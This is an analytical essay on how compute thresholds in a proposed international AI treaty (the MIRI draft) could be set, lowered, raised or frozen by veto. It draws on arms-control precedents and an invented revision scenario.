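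The main danger is a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency. The transformer's estimated sevenfold saving in computing power equals about twenty years of progress at 10% a year. A research ban would also make such a jump harder to detect, because researchers who found one would have good reason not to publish it. The technical body should therefore keep a small team that tests promising methods itself. A test run of 10²² FLOP costs roughly $10,000, so the tests would be affordable. They would count as restricted research, so Article VIII would need to permit them expressly.

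### Measured limits in arms control

Arms control agreements have used numbers like these for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for medical, pharmaceutical and protective research. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total. Most production must take place in a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other non-military research does not have to be declared.

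The negotiators wanted to allow enough for work such as testing gas masks and antidotes, but not enough to fight a war. They set the limit at one tonne, about a forty-thousandth of the stockpile that Russia declared, and it has never changed. Countries have changed other details. For example, in 1999 they dropped the advance notice required for shipping up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison that laboratories use in medical diagnosis, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of most dangerous chemicals.

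The Chemical Weapons Convention is an imperfect model for a FLOP ceiling because a tonne of sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, while the danger of a given amount of computation can change. The convention's tiers are more useful to copy. A very small experiment needs no paperwork, a larger one needs an approved laboratory, and a cap on the country's total stops it from building an arsenal through many small exempt experiments. The MIRI draft has the first two tiers but no national cap.

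The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a political bargain that American and Soviet negotiators reached in a few weeks before a 1974 summit. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers could detect much smaller explosions, so the limits of detection did not determine the number. The limit was to apply only from March 1976, and both countries tested larger warheads before then. If a lower ceiling on computing power came with a long notice period, AI companies would have the same incentive to run larger experiments before it applied.

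The figure never changed, but the two countries argued for years about how to tell whether a test had exceeded it. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because American analysts had not fully allowed for differences between the rock at the Soviet and American test sites. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules. The two countries had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A FLOP ceiling needs a similar allowance, since laboratories can only estimate in advance how many operations a run will use.

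The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest precedent for licensed research on a technology that keeps improving. For ten years, it limited Iran's main enrichment plant to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest model. Iran could continue research on a few advanced models but had to mix their output back together so that no enriched uranium accumulated. After eight and a half years, it could begin testing its two most advanced models in groups of up to 30.

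Negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months, so they chose a combination of limits on centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level that achieved this. Drafters of AI limits could likewise start from how long a secret training run should take, as the MIRI draft does with its two-year run on 16 chips. They could also copy the rule about output by requiring a laboratory to delete a risky model once the study ends.

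The parties never renegotiated the research schedule. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran abandoned the research limits in September 2019. Iran then learned to run advanced centrifuges at scale, and returning to the old limits would not have erased that knowledge. The schedule also relaxed the limits on set dates, regardless of what inspectors had found. Ending AI restrictions automatically on a set date would be risky, because nobody can predict when researchers will know how to build the next system safely.

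### One revision from trigger to new number

An invented case shows how a revision under the MIRI draft could work. When the agreement begins, the technical body trains reference models at several sizes using the methods of the time and records their test results. Two years later, a laboratory trains an approved model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. On 1 March, tests show that it performs as well as the reference model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory had filtered its data in a new way, which inspectors had allowed under a broad entry on the list of techniques.

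The technical body repeats the run three times. On 1,000 H100s this takes about a week and costs around $600,000. The results suggest that the method makes training four to seven times as efficient, with a best estimate of five. To keep permitted models at their original level, the ceiling would have to fall to between 2.5 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²³.

On 15 March, the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 1.4 × 10²³, the strict end of the range. This makes sense for a temporary order, because a limit that is too strict would hold laboratories back for only a month. Both Council members then have until 14 April to agree on a lasting figure, and they choose 2 × 10²³. If either had refused, the ceiling would have returned to 10²⁴.

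The technical body would have to test the other thresholds separately. If the filter made small runs only three times as efficient, the approval trigger would fall from 10²² to 3.3 × 10²¹. The filter might not help reinforcement learning at all, in which case the post-training limit could stay where it was.

The cluster limit is harder to change. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the old ceiling but only 146 days to reach the new one. Restoring the two years would mean monitoring every cluster above 3.2 H100-equivalents, including ordinary eight-chip servers. The Director-General can order this immediately, but the draft gives governments 120 days to register and move the larger clusters it covers at first. If an emergency order lapsed after thirty days, governments would not yet have moved most of the small clusters.

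The technical body could also remove the new filter from the approved list and leave the ceiling unchanged. That would be easier on laboratories using older methods. But it would not affect runs below 10²², which may use any method the research restrictions allow, or secret runs by anyone who had learned about the filter.

### Experiments under way

Suppose another laboratory started an approved 70-day run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP on 1 February, using 100 H100s. By 15 March it has used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the temporary ceiling. The draft has no specific rule for this case. Article IV requires a country that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it, and allows the run to resume only with the technical body's approval. Read literally, this applies even to a run that was legal when it began.

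A sensible rule would depend on the method as well as the total. If the laboratory is not using the new filter, its model is no more dangerous than it was when inspectors approved it, so the technical body could test the latest checkpoint and let the run finish. If the laboratory is using the filter, it should save the model and stop until the Council decides.

It would be safer to apply a lower ceiling at once, and give laboratories individual permission to finish existing work, than to protect them with a long notice period. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 180 days before a technical change takes effect. In that time, a company with 1,000 H100s could complete 15 runs at the old ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

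Changing the limits midway can spoil a study that compares several models. If a team has trained one model on ordinary data and a lower ceiling then prevents it from training the second on data without the dangerous biology, the first run is largely wasted. A licence could approve the whole series of runs and guarantee its limits for, say, six months unless the technical body finds a danger in that experiment.

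### When to raise a limit

A ceiling can also be too low. MIRI says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, and warns that an unnecessarily low threshold would sacrifice a great deal of value. If several years of tests showed that algorithms had stopped improving and that permitted models were far from dangerous, it would be hard to justify keeping the original cautious limit.

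Better verification could also justify revising the limits. Scher and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips would allow more uses with fewer inspections. They suggest much stricter conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether. These include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project.

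Raising a limit should take longer than lowering it, because a regulator can reverse a mistaken reduction, but by the time it reverses a mistaken increase, somebody may already have trained and copied a dangerous model. A cautious regulator would raise the limit by a factor of two or three, test the first models trained at the new size, and wait for the results before raising it further. Where only one kind of research needs larger runs, an exception for that research is safer than a higher limit for everybody.

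Commercial pressure can also raise a limit. In 1997 Congress required American companies to notify the government before exporting computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit, and by early 2002 successive presidents had raised it to 190,000 million. Raising it was reasonable because the rule was meant to control rare equipment. Under an AI ban, a larger run would be no safer just because many companies could afford it.

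The MIRI draft handles this pressure fairly well. The Director-General's emergency power applies only when inaction poses a security risk, so the Director-General could rarely use it to raise the ceiling, and a lasting increase needs the agreement of both Council members. Scher and colleagues consider this resistance to short-term pressure a strength.

### When a veto freezes the number

The same veto can keep a ceiling too high. A Council member might refuse a reduction because it doubts the measurements, because its companies plan larger runs, or because it has found the better algorithm itself and wants to use it. Adding members would make agreement harder, since each would have a veto. If each member independently supported a reduction nine times in ten, a two-member Council would agree to it 81% of the time and a five-member Council only 59% of the time.

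Some other powers in the draft would limit the damage. Either country's inspectors could refuse large runs without changing the ceiling. The technical body could pause a class of runs, and the pause would not expire after thirty days, so a member that wanted to end it would have to veto it openly. A country could also set a lower ceiling in its own law.

None of this helps much below 10²² FLOP. If algorithms became ten times as efficient and the Council could not agree, anyone could train the equivalent of a 10²³ FLOP run without approval in about a week on 16 undeclared H100s. The veto therefore weakens the approval trigger and the cluster limit most, although the ceiling would probably get most of the attention.

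Other treaties avoid giving each country a veto over technical changes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect if no country objects within 90 days. If one objects, the full conference can still approve the change by a two-thirds majority. Scher and colleagues suggest their draft could borrow this easier procedure.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further by letting a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds all parties without a new treaty. The original 1987 text would have halved the use of certain chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had agreed that developed countries would stop producing them almost entirely by 1996. In practice the parties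 have made such changes by consensus, but each government knew the others could outvote it.

The United States and China would probably not accept being outvoted on AI, but they might accept a schedule that lowers the thresholds each month unless both agree to suspend it. A government that wanted to stop the reductions would then have to persuade the other. To keep one country from forcing the thresholds down indefinitely, the schedule could pause at an agreed minimum, such as 10²³ FLOP for new models, until both had reviewed the evidence.
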